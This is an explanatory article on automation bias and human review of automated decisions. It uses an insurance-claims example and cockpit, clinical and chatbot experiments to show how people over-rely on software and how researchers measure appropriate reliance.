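# Over-reliance on automated decisions and human review as a check

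## What are automation bias and human review?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other available evidence, even when the output is wrong. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It can now affect anyone whose scan, benefit claim, loan application or exam script passes through software before a person approves the result. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person with the power to change the output examines it before it takes effect or on appeal.

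For example, an insurer might receive a claim for water damage to a kitchen. Its software compares the claim with past ones, gives it a fraud score of 82 out of 100 and recommends refusal. A clerk receives the recommendation with the policyholder's photographs and a plumber's invoice, and decides whether to pay. The software is a decision aid, a tool that recommends, scores or drafts a decision for a person to accept or change. The clerk is the reviewer, and if she pays despite the recommendation, her decision is an override.

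Suppose the score is wrong because the software has confused the policyholder with someone of the same name. If the clerk relies on the score and refuses the claim, she makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong automated output. She makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the software did not flag it, such as when she pays a claim with a forged invoice that received a low score. Both are forms of over-reliance, which is accepting automated outputs that she should have rejected. Under-reliance is rejecting outputs that she should have accepted, such as when she dismisses a correct fraud warning because the last three were false alarms. Because overrides can be mistakes too, a high number of them does not prove that she is reviewing well.

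Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants. If the software gets one case in ten wrong and a clerk opens only one file in fifty, she is complacent even in a week when she happens to let no errors through.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that the word "bias" fits only when the person had access to contrary evidence. A clerk who sees only the score may refuse the same genuine claim, but she has nothing to weigh against the score, so her mistake comes from how the insurer designed the process.

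### Three places for a person

An insurer can put its clerk at different points in the process. She may approve each decision before it takes effect. She may monitor totals and warnings while the system pays and refuses claims on its own, and step in when something looks wrong. Or she may handle appeals, reading only the cases that policyholders contest.

Approval and appeal are human review in the strict sense, because the clerk examines a particular output. Supervision is more like a pilot monitoring an autopilot, and the typical failure is an omission error, in which nobody checks for a problem because no warning appeared. A clerk who approves each decision sees every case, but with the recommendation already on her screen. The appeals clerk has the help of a policyholder who disputes the decision and brings documents. But nobody appeals against a payment, so she never sees the forged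 claims that the software approved.

### From the cockpit to the laboratory

The idea of automation bias took shape in the 1990s, when airlines were giving more monitoring to flight computers. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put crews through a simulated engine emergency. Jovchevski and colleagues report that an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and that 75 per cent of them did so, while 25 per cent of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

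Kathleen Mosier then worked with Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. In one simulator flight in this research, between Los Angeles and San Francisco, the display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, as a shortcut instead of carefully checking other information.

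Other researchers approached the subject through trust and workload. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance, from disuse, in which people neglect automation that would have served them better than their own methods. Disuse corresponds closely to under-reliance, and the distinction usefully treats both as failures. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought together the separate research on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people even when they had only one task, such as reading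 a heart trace with computer support.

None of the cockpit studies settled whether pilots missed things because of the automation or because people miss things anyway. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) addressed this question by running the same flight task with and without a decision aid. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

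Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or one or more gauges moved into a red zone. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters told this group that the monitor could miss events or give faulty directions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

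The monitor's faults were seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that experimenters deliberately place among real ones to test whether people notice. It gave no alert for six events and a wrong direction for six others. The results of the students without the monitor approximate the unaided baseline, which is how well the same people would decide the same cases without the aid.

| Average per student | With the monitor | Without it |
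|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 at which the monitor was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | no directions given |
| Correct responses at the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses at all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the monitor missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for the students without it. They also followed 65 per cent of the wrong directions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. They thought the monitor could make mistakes, guessing on average that it caught about 81 per cent of events, when it actually caught 94 per cent.

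The difference between 41 and 3 per cent is the firmest result because both groups faced identical events. Any button press counted as noticing an event, even the wrong one, so these figures measure attention, not accuracy. The 65 per cent is harder to interpret because it has no baseline, as students without a monitor could not follow a wrong direction.

Over all 100 events, the students with the monitor did better than those without it, because they gained about eleven correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six to the monitor's faults. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the published paper's abstract that participants without the monitor outperformed the others, but that is true only of the events where the monitor failed. The net effect depends on how often the monitor fails. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable monitor, which is doubtful, the benefit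 would have disappeared once it failed at about a fifth of events.

### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

The experiment did not show why students followed a wrong direction. They may not have looked at the gauge, or they may have seen it and believed the monitor instead.

Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios that clearly presented both sources. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show engine 2 failing. Across eighteen versions, Skitka varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport. The students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their average was 0.01. Responses to two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, again showed no general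 preference for the computer, but they did tend to favour whichever source called for action. That tendency may account for part of the 65 per cent, because the monitor's wrong directions called for the students to act when the gauges often implied that they should do nothing.

Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check, rather than checked and discounted what they saw. The inference is reasonable but not certain. Her students were given both reliabilities as percentages, which a clerk with a fraud score and a plumber's invoice does not have.

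Jovchevski and colleagues at Delft University of Technology have since named the two possibilities. In weak automation bias, a person follows the automated output, or takes the absence of an alert to mean nothing is wrong, without consulting accessible evidence to the contrary, as when a clerk never opens the invoice. In strong automation bias, the person considers that evidence but still follows the system, as when a clerk reads the invoice, thinks the claim is genuine, and refuses it because the score is 82.

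They cite a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues for the weak form. In it, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice. One reason was that the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

Evidence for the strong form must show that people had first formed their own view. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect in a game of trust between strangers.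 Among players who had judged their partner very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice attributed to a human expert made no significant difference.

A pathologist who is unsure of her own estimate and has had good experience with an automated system may have reason to defer to it. But Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's real performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They describe a loan officer who is inclined to favour an applicant with irregular earnings but doubts his own judgement and accepts the software's high-risk label, although he knows that the training data contained few such workers. His self-doubt does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the label.

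The loan officer is a convincing example, but the pathology figures are less convincing. Nobody could tell in advance which changes of mind would be among the 29 and which among the 38, so a reviewer's policy of deferring has to be judged on its record over many cases. A margin of nine in 67 is thin evidence that these experts deferred too much. The advice game is better support for the strong form, since the label alone influenced people.

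The distinction matters most when deciding who is to blame for a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak automation bias as a kind of negligence. The clerk had the invoice and her job was to read it, so by not reading it she exposed the policyholder to avoidable harm. That charge does not fit a clerk who did read the invoice. On their account, she is at fault for deferring to the software, because she treated its judgement as more authoritative than her own and so gave up the judgement her role required. The insurer may not be able to tell the two cases apart from its records, because both files end in the same refusal. It would have to know whether the clerk opened the invoice and what she made of it.

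Some bad sign-offs fit neither category. If the clerk has more claims than anyone could check, Jovchevski and colleagues would not call her errors automation bias. They also distinguish automation bias from deference caused by institutional pressure. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could predict behaviour but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk. A clerk who must justify every override to her manager, but never an acceptance, is in much the same position. When errors come from overload or institutional pressure, most of the blame shifts from the reviewer to whoever arranged the work.

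Recent definitions keep the core of the cockpit idea but apply it more widely. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the term for over-reliance on automated recommendations in fields such as healthcare, law and public administration. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had an advisory panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". Taken literally, this definition describes only the strong form, but the causes the report gives cover both forms: people overlook signs of error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

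Bengio and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis as evidence that automation bias persists with newer tools, along with an experiment in which a chatbot's writing help shifted writers' opinions towards those it suggested. They also describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. The size of the bias and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice, and that long-term studies are scarce.

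## Why do people come to trust what the software says?

A clerk may accept a fraud score because she trusts the software, or because she has too many claims to check each one. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a research review, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it also depends on workload, time and the person's confidence in her own ability to do the task. People therefore accept wrong outputs for several reasons that have little to do with trust.

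### Learning from a good record

People learn to trust a system mainly by watching it work. Lee and See describe a loop in which an operator who relies on a system sees it perform well, trusts it more and relies on it more. She may also watch it less closely, so her trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In one of their examples, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

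Learning from a record is sensible, but the record a reviewer sees may be very short. Suppose the insurer's software gets one claim in ten wrong, and the clerk opens ten files out of 500. There is a 35 per cent chance that the software got all ten right, in which case even a perfectly attentive clerk would conclude that it is very good.

When operators notice a fault, their trust falls and then recovers gradually. Lee and Moray, whose work the review covers, modelled these changes among people running a simulated plant. Their equation, which lets the effect of a fault fade over time, accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. Those operators could see the faults, but a clerk who refuses a genuine claim may never find out that it was genuine.

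People can also trust a system before they have any experience of it. Muir and Moray found that operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it highly from the start. In another experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. An enthusiastic colleague could presumably raise trust in a fraud score in the same way.

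### Attention elsewhere

A clerk who doesn't trust the software much can still miss an error because she is looking at something else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias. Lee and See compare two older experiments that illustrate this role. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone found that people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all failures. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people detected fewer failures in highly reliable automation when they also had other tasks.

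Parasuraman and his colleagues repeated the 1993 experiment with highly experienced pilots, in case the original participants' inexperience explained the findings, and later with infrequent faults, in case the automation had failed unrealistically often. The findings were the same. Competition for attention cannot be the whole explanation, since the review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people with a single task. Its role still suggests that an insurer cannot solve the problem by telling clerks to concentrate. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

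### Believing the software knows better

A reviewer may look carefully and still defer, because she thinks the software is better at the task than she is. Much of the recent evidence on this comes from studies of chatbots. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

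In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 others could consult ChatGPT on each question if they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation each time. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. The model was GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026, but its ability at puzzles hardly matters here because the researchers planted the errors.

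Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while continuing to think about the rest. Cognitive surrender resembles weak automation bias, except that the evidence the person fails to consult is her own reasoning.

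The third experiment tested whether motivation helps. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The others received neither the rewards nor the feedback. Everyone had the chatbot on all but one randomly placed question, which provided a baseline for performance without it.

| Correct answers, per cent | Without AI | AI correct | AI wrong | Average with AI |
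|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 51.3 |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 49.6 |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 63.3 |

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, so some of those who gave the same answer would have made that mistake without it. The drop in scores from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm. Correct advice raised scores by about 25 points, so people with access to a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still did slightly better overall than people without one. For someone who wanted a decent score with little effort, accepting its answers was not a bad policy.

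Participants who received payment and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others, and followed correct advice slightly more often. Shaw and Nave reasonably take this as a reduction in cognitive surrender. But these participants also became much better at solving the puzzles on their own, so wrong advice lowered their scores by about 19 points, compared with 12 for the others, and on average the chatbot no longer helped them. The baselines in this experiment come from one question per person, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

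Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Average confidence in the first experiment was 77.0 per cent with the chatbot and 65.3 per cent without it, and it did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid for accuracy. The AI in that study was designed to be almost always wrong, so the effect of a mostly reliable one remains untested. Such false certainty would matter in an insurer's office, because a clerk who admits she does not know can ask for more documents or pass the file to a colleague.

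Belief in the software's competence seems to play a part. In the first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times higher for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less. However, participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so the ratings may partly reflect how the session went, or how they thought it went.

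### Confident wording

Many people suspect that chatbots persuade because they write so fluently. A chatbot can present a guess in the same polished sentences as a fact, without the hesitation a guessing colleague often shows. Shaw and Nave list fluent and confident delivery among the likely causes of cognitive surrender, and in their third experiment people were about equally confident whether the advice was right or wrong. But the chatbot presented its wrong answers confidently throughout, so the researchers had no hesitant version to compare. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also did not test whether human-like cues cause cognitive surrender.

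Older work suggests that confident wording affects people differently. According to Lee and See, computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to people with dominant personalities, while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". That research looked at whether users accepted the software and did not measure whether they caught its mistakes. Fluency may well matter, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the software's good record or the user's divided attention.

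### Who feels responsible

Lee and See describe an experiment which suggests that reviewers may not feel less answerable for a decision they share with software. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had people operate a pasteurisation plant and let them hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to someone they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. People were more willing to delegate to the supposed colleague when they thought they seemed untrustworthy, but this made no difference to how willing they were to delegate to the machine. One explanation is that operators see responsibility as shared when they work with a colleague, but as entirely their own when they work with a machine.

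However, a plant operator in an experiment has no manager or professional body to think about. The Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred risk-assessment software because it lowered their professional risk could be wrong to expect that protection. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, the academic Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 paper that the person in a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame when the whole system malfunctions. A clerk who expects to share the blame but ends up bearing it alone will have checked the software's output less than was in her own interest.

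### When checking is worth the effort

Checking takes effort, and how much depends partly on how the software presents its help. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) compared three kinds of chatbot assistance: instructions for doing the task, the answer alone, and both together. Writing about his research in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he reports that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. This reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors when the system later gave incorrect guidance.

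A plausible explanation is the effort of checking. People who follow instructions have to work through the task and may notice when something does not fit, whereas people who receive the answer must do the task separately to check it, which uses up most of the time the answer saved. Spatola's 2026 article describes these results without figures, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

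A simple model compares the effort with what a check is worth to the reviewer. She gains from checking when

p × q × L > c

where p is the software's error rate, q is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the reviewer's own loss from a missed error and c is the cost of a check. Suppose a check costs the clerk £3 worth of her time and finds four errors in five (q = 0.8), and a missed error costs her £100 in trouble with her manager. If the software gets 5 per cent of claims wrong, the average check saves her £4, so it is worth doing. If the software improves and gets only 1 per cent wrong, the check saves her 80p and still costs £3. She is now better off accepting every recommendation.

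For the policyholder, however, checking is worthwhile. If a wrong refusal costs him £1,000, the average check is worth £8 to him at an error rate of 1 per cent, more than the £3 it costs. Checking 1,000 claims would cost £3,000 and catch eight of the ten errors, saving policyholders £8,000 but the clerk only £800. She can therefore reasonably decide not to check, without being biased or lazy, even though her decision harms policyholders. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile for policyholders when the error rate is above 0.375 per cent, but for her only when it is above 3.75 per cent, so their interests conflict between those rates.

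The same model helps to sort the other mechanisms. A clerk acts on the error rate she believes the software has, so a long run of correct outputs makes checking seem less worthwhile. If she doubts her own ability, she expects her checks to find less. When she has other tasks, each check takes time she needs for them. If she feels that the software shares the blame, she expects to lose less from a mistake. These effects can add up, so a clerk who is slightly too trusting, slightly unsure of herself and rather busy may stop checking altogether, even though none of these would have stopped her on its own.

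More accurate software can therefore make review harder to pay for. Suppose the insurer offers the clerk a bonus for each error she finds, and she has no other reason to check. The bonus must exceed £75 at an error rate of 5 per cent, £375 at 1 per cent and £3,750 at 0.1 per cent. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this kind of problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep oversight consistent rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. An organisation may rationally delay adopting better AI, do without oversight and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

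The problem eases if the reviewer can tell where errors are likely. If all the errors in the 1 per cent case fall within a recognisable tenth of claims, such as those with handwritten invoices, the error rate within that tenth is 10 per cent. Checking a claim in that tenth saves the clerk £8, and she can reasonably skip the rest.

Few reviewers do this calculation, and the experiments only partly fit the model. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the bonus made mistakes more costly and participants rejected more wrong advice, as expected. But the feedback also taught them how often the chatbot was wrong, and the two effects can't be separated. The second experiment fits less well. Some participants had only 30 seconds per question, which should have made checking harder and deference more common. Yet they followed wrong advice about as often as participants without a time limit, at 72.3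 per cent compared with 74.6 per cent. The countdown also left them less time to consult the chatbot, so this was not a clean test.

### Why some people reject algorithms instead

People do not always defer to algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

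These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had watched the algorithm fail, while Logg and colleagues studied people's first response to advice. Prior expectations also matter. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it when they discovered it was imperfect. The same researchers found that people were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, although they said they preferred the automated aid. A questionnaire about trust in software may therefore poorly predict what reviewers will do after the software makes its first visible mistake.

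People do not always stop relying on software when they see mistakes, though. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received feedback could see that they were getting questions wrong, yet they still followed more than half of the wrong advice they consulted. Much of the response to mistakes depends on how confident people are in their own ability to do the task. Lee and Moray found that operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the system tended to take manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the automatic controller. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

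People can be as wrong about their own ability as they are about the software's. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, researchers based the automation on participants' own behaviour, so that it performed exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

Trust is often specific to one part of a system, so a reviewer can rely too little on one part and too much on another. In some of the plant experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. An insurance clerk who investigates a high fraud score and finds nothing wrong has seen the software fail. When she pays a forged claim with a low score, she usually doesn't find out that it was forged. After a year of this, she may dismiss the software's warnings too readily and still believe its low scores.

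## How is automation bias measured?

A clerk who wrongly refuses a claim after seeing a wrong fraud score might have refused it anyway. To tell whether the score caused the refusal, researchers need to know what she thought of the claim before she saw the score. In the standard experiment, a person judges a case alone, sees the software's output, which the researchers have sometimes made wrong on purpose, and then judges the case again. Researchers call this design a judge-advisor system, a name from older studies of how people use advice from other people.

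Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. In 20 of them, participants gave a judgement before seeing the advice. The experiments varied much more in what they calculated from the answers, and different calculations can produce very different figures from the same answers.

### One thousand claims

Suppose the insurance clerk decides whether each of 1,000 claims is genuine or fraudulent. The software gets 100 of them wrong. On her own, she correctly judges 70 of those 100 claims and 720 of the 900 that the software gets right. After seeing the software's outputs, she switches from right to wrong on 28 claims and from wrong to right on 135, and changes nothing else.

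| Her first judgement | Software's output | Her final judgement | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 720 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 135 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 42 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 28 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 30 |

With the software's help, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 79.0 to 89.7 per cent. But the software alone scores 90.0 per cent, and she misses 58 of its 100 errors.

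Harmful switching is the share of correct first judgements that a person abandons after seeing a wrong output. The clerk had 70 such judgements and abandoned 28, so her rate is 40 per cent. Beneficial switching is the share of wrong first judgements that a person corrects after seeing a right output. The clerk corrected 135 out of 180, or 75 per cent. Her overall gain of 107 correct claims is 135 minus 28, so reporting only the gain would hide the 28 correct answers she abandoned.

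Studies divide the number of harmful switches by different totals. The clerk's 28 switches are 40 per cent of the cases in which a harmful switch was possible, 28 per cent of the software's errors, and 2.8 per cent of all claims. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the experiment with 28 pathology experts, reports an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, which is 38 harmful switches out of all 560 assisted estimates. That rate should be compared with the clerk's 2.8 per cent, not her 40 per cent, because both are shares of all cases.

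The commission and omission error rates each cover one type of software error. Suppose 60 of the software's 100 errors are recommendations to refuse genuine claims, and 40 are low scores for forged ones. If the clerk refuses 36 of the 60 genuine claims, her commission error rate is 60 per cent. If she pays 22 of the 40 forged ones, her omission error rate is 55 per cent.

These rates also need a baseline. If, without the software, she would have refused 18 of the genuine claims and paid 12 of the forged ones, the software accounts for 18 of her 36 wrong refusals and 10 of her 22 wrong payments. Strictly, only those 10 payments are omission errors, because she would have missed the other 12 forgeries anyway.

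### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Some experiments report how often people agree with the software, or how often they change their answers after seeing its output. The clerk's final judgement matches the software's output on 913 claims, and she changes her mind on 163. Neither number shows whether she was right to agree or to change her mind. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported agreement and eight reported switching, with many reporting both. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance.

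The traditional measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a person ends up accepting, which is 58 per cent for the clerk. Her under-reliance is 5 per cent, since she rejects 45 of the 900 correct outputs. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that such figures do not separate cases where the software changes the person's mind from cases where it only repeats what she already thought. They consider the difference ethically important, because a person whom the software led into a mistake is in a different position from one who could not have solved the case alone.

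They therefore proposed a pair of measures that use only the cases where the first judgement and the output differ in correctness. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions as two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first judgements followed by right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

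The clerk's relative AI reliance is 135 ÷ 180, or 75 per cent, the same as her rate of beneficial switching. Her relative self-reliance is 42 ÷ 70, or 60 per cent, which is 100 per cent minus her 40 per cent rate of harmful switching.

Both measures leave out the 720 claims on which the clerk and the software were right from the start, because nobody can tell what she was relying on when all the answers agree. They also leave out the 30 claims on which both were wrong. Leaving out those 30 is reasonable for a psychologist studying how software changes minds, but less so for an insurer checking whether human review works, because a policyholder with a genuine claim loses his money in those cases too. For that purpose, the relevant figure is the 58 errors that got through.

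The two measures are most useful together. A clerk who always follows the software has a relative AI reliance of 100 per cent and a relative self-reliance of zero. One who always ignores it has the reverse, and one who tosses a coin whenever she disagrees with it scores about 50 per cent on each. In all three cases the figures add up to about 100, because the clerk treats right and wrong outputs alike. The clerk in the example switches after 75 per cent of the right outputs that contradict her and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so her scores are 75 and 60 per cent, which add up to 135. The gap of 35 percentage points between her switching rates shows that she can partly tell right outputs from wrong ones.

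Measuring only one kind of reliance can be misleading. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining AI advice. Relative AI reliance was higher among people whose explanations included examples than among those who saw only which features had influenced the software. A researcher who measured only this would have reported that examples help. But people who saw examples also had lower relative self-reliance than people who received no explanation. The two effects cannot simply be subtracted from each other because the comparison groups differ.

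An overall score for appropriate reliance can mislead. If most advice is correct, anything that makes people accept more of it will raise the score, even if they get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, a difference that could easily be chance, and there was no sign that explanations helped them distinguish right advice from wrong.

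### Choosing a comparison group

A person's first judgement serves as the baseline for her second, but people also change their minds just from looking again. Researchers could measure how often this happens by having another group judge the same claims twice without any software. If 5 out of 70 right answers became wrong on the second look, the software would account for only about 23 of the clerk's 28 harmful switches.

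Asking people for a first judgement may also affect their final one. A clerk who has already chosen an answer can compare it with the software's score, but at work she usually sees the recommendation as soon as she opens the file. Such experiments may therefore underestimate over-reliance in an office. Another design, which Skitka and her colleagues used in their flight task, gives one group the software from the start and compares it with a group that has none. This is closer to real work, but it measures only the average effect and cannot identify which people changed their minds because of the software.

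The choice of comparison group determines what a researcher can conclude. Take the 100 claims on which the software is wrong:

| What the group sees | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No advice | 70 |
| Wrong advice, labelled as software | 42 |
| Correct advice, labelled as software | 92 |
| The same wrong advice, labelled as a colleague's | 60 |

The figures for correct advice and for the colleague's advice are additional assumptions. The harm from wrong advice, compared with no advice, is 28 percentage points. The gap between wrong and correct advice is 50 points, but 22 of those are the benefit of correct advice. A study that compared only wrong and correct advice would show that the quality of the advice matters, but not whether people with wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

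Neither comparison shows that people trust machines in particular, because people also follow wrong advice from colleagues. Isolating the effect of the software label requires a group that sees the same wrong advice under a colleague's name. In the table, wrong advice from any source lowers the score by 10 points, and the software label lowers it by another 18. If the group shown a colleague's name had also scored 42, the clerk's mistakes would show that she is easily swayed, but not that she is biased towards software.

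The trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues included a comparison of this kind, so its result is unusually good evidence about the effect of the label itself. However, participants who assume that the software is right 95 per cent of the time and a colleague 80 per cent have a sensible reason to follow the software more often. Researchers can address this by telling participants that both advisers have the same record of accuracy.

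### What people say and what they do

People's stated trust in an AI system only moderately predicts their behaviour, so questionnaires are cheaper than experiments but can't fully replace them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which means stated reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. Agreement is also not the same as good judgement, as the clerk's 913 matching claims illustrate.

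*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study that compared health workers' trust and behaviour case by case. It recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the recommendation was correct, and gained or lost ten points.

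The average of the three ratings was about 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjustment for other factors. Yet participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), compared with 84 per cent of the correct ones (568 of 680). That difference is not nearly large enough to make their acceptance a safe check.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that trust comes in degrees, while a person must either accept or reject a recommendation. A nurse who rates correct recommendations a 5 and wrong ones a 4 may accept both. Her lower rating shows that something about the wrong ones bothered her, but not that she recognised the errors and accepted them anyway. Choudhury and colleagues are careful about this point, and did not test whether an individual participant's trust led to a particular decision.

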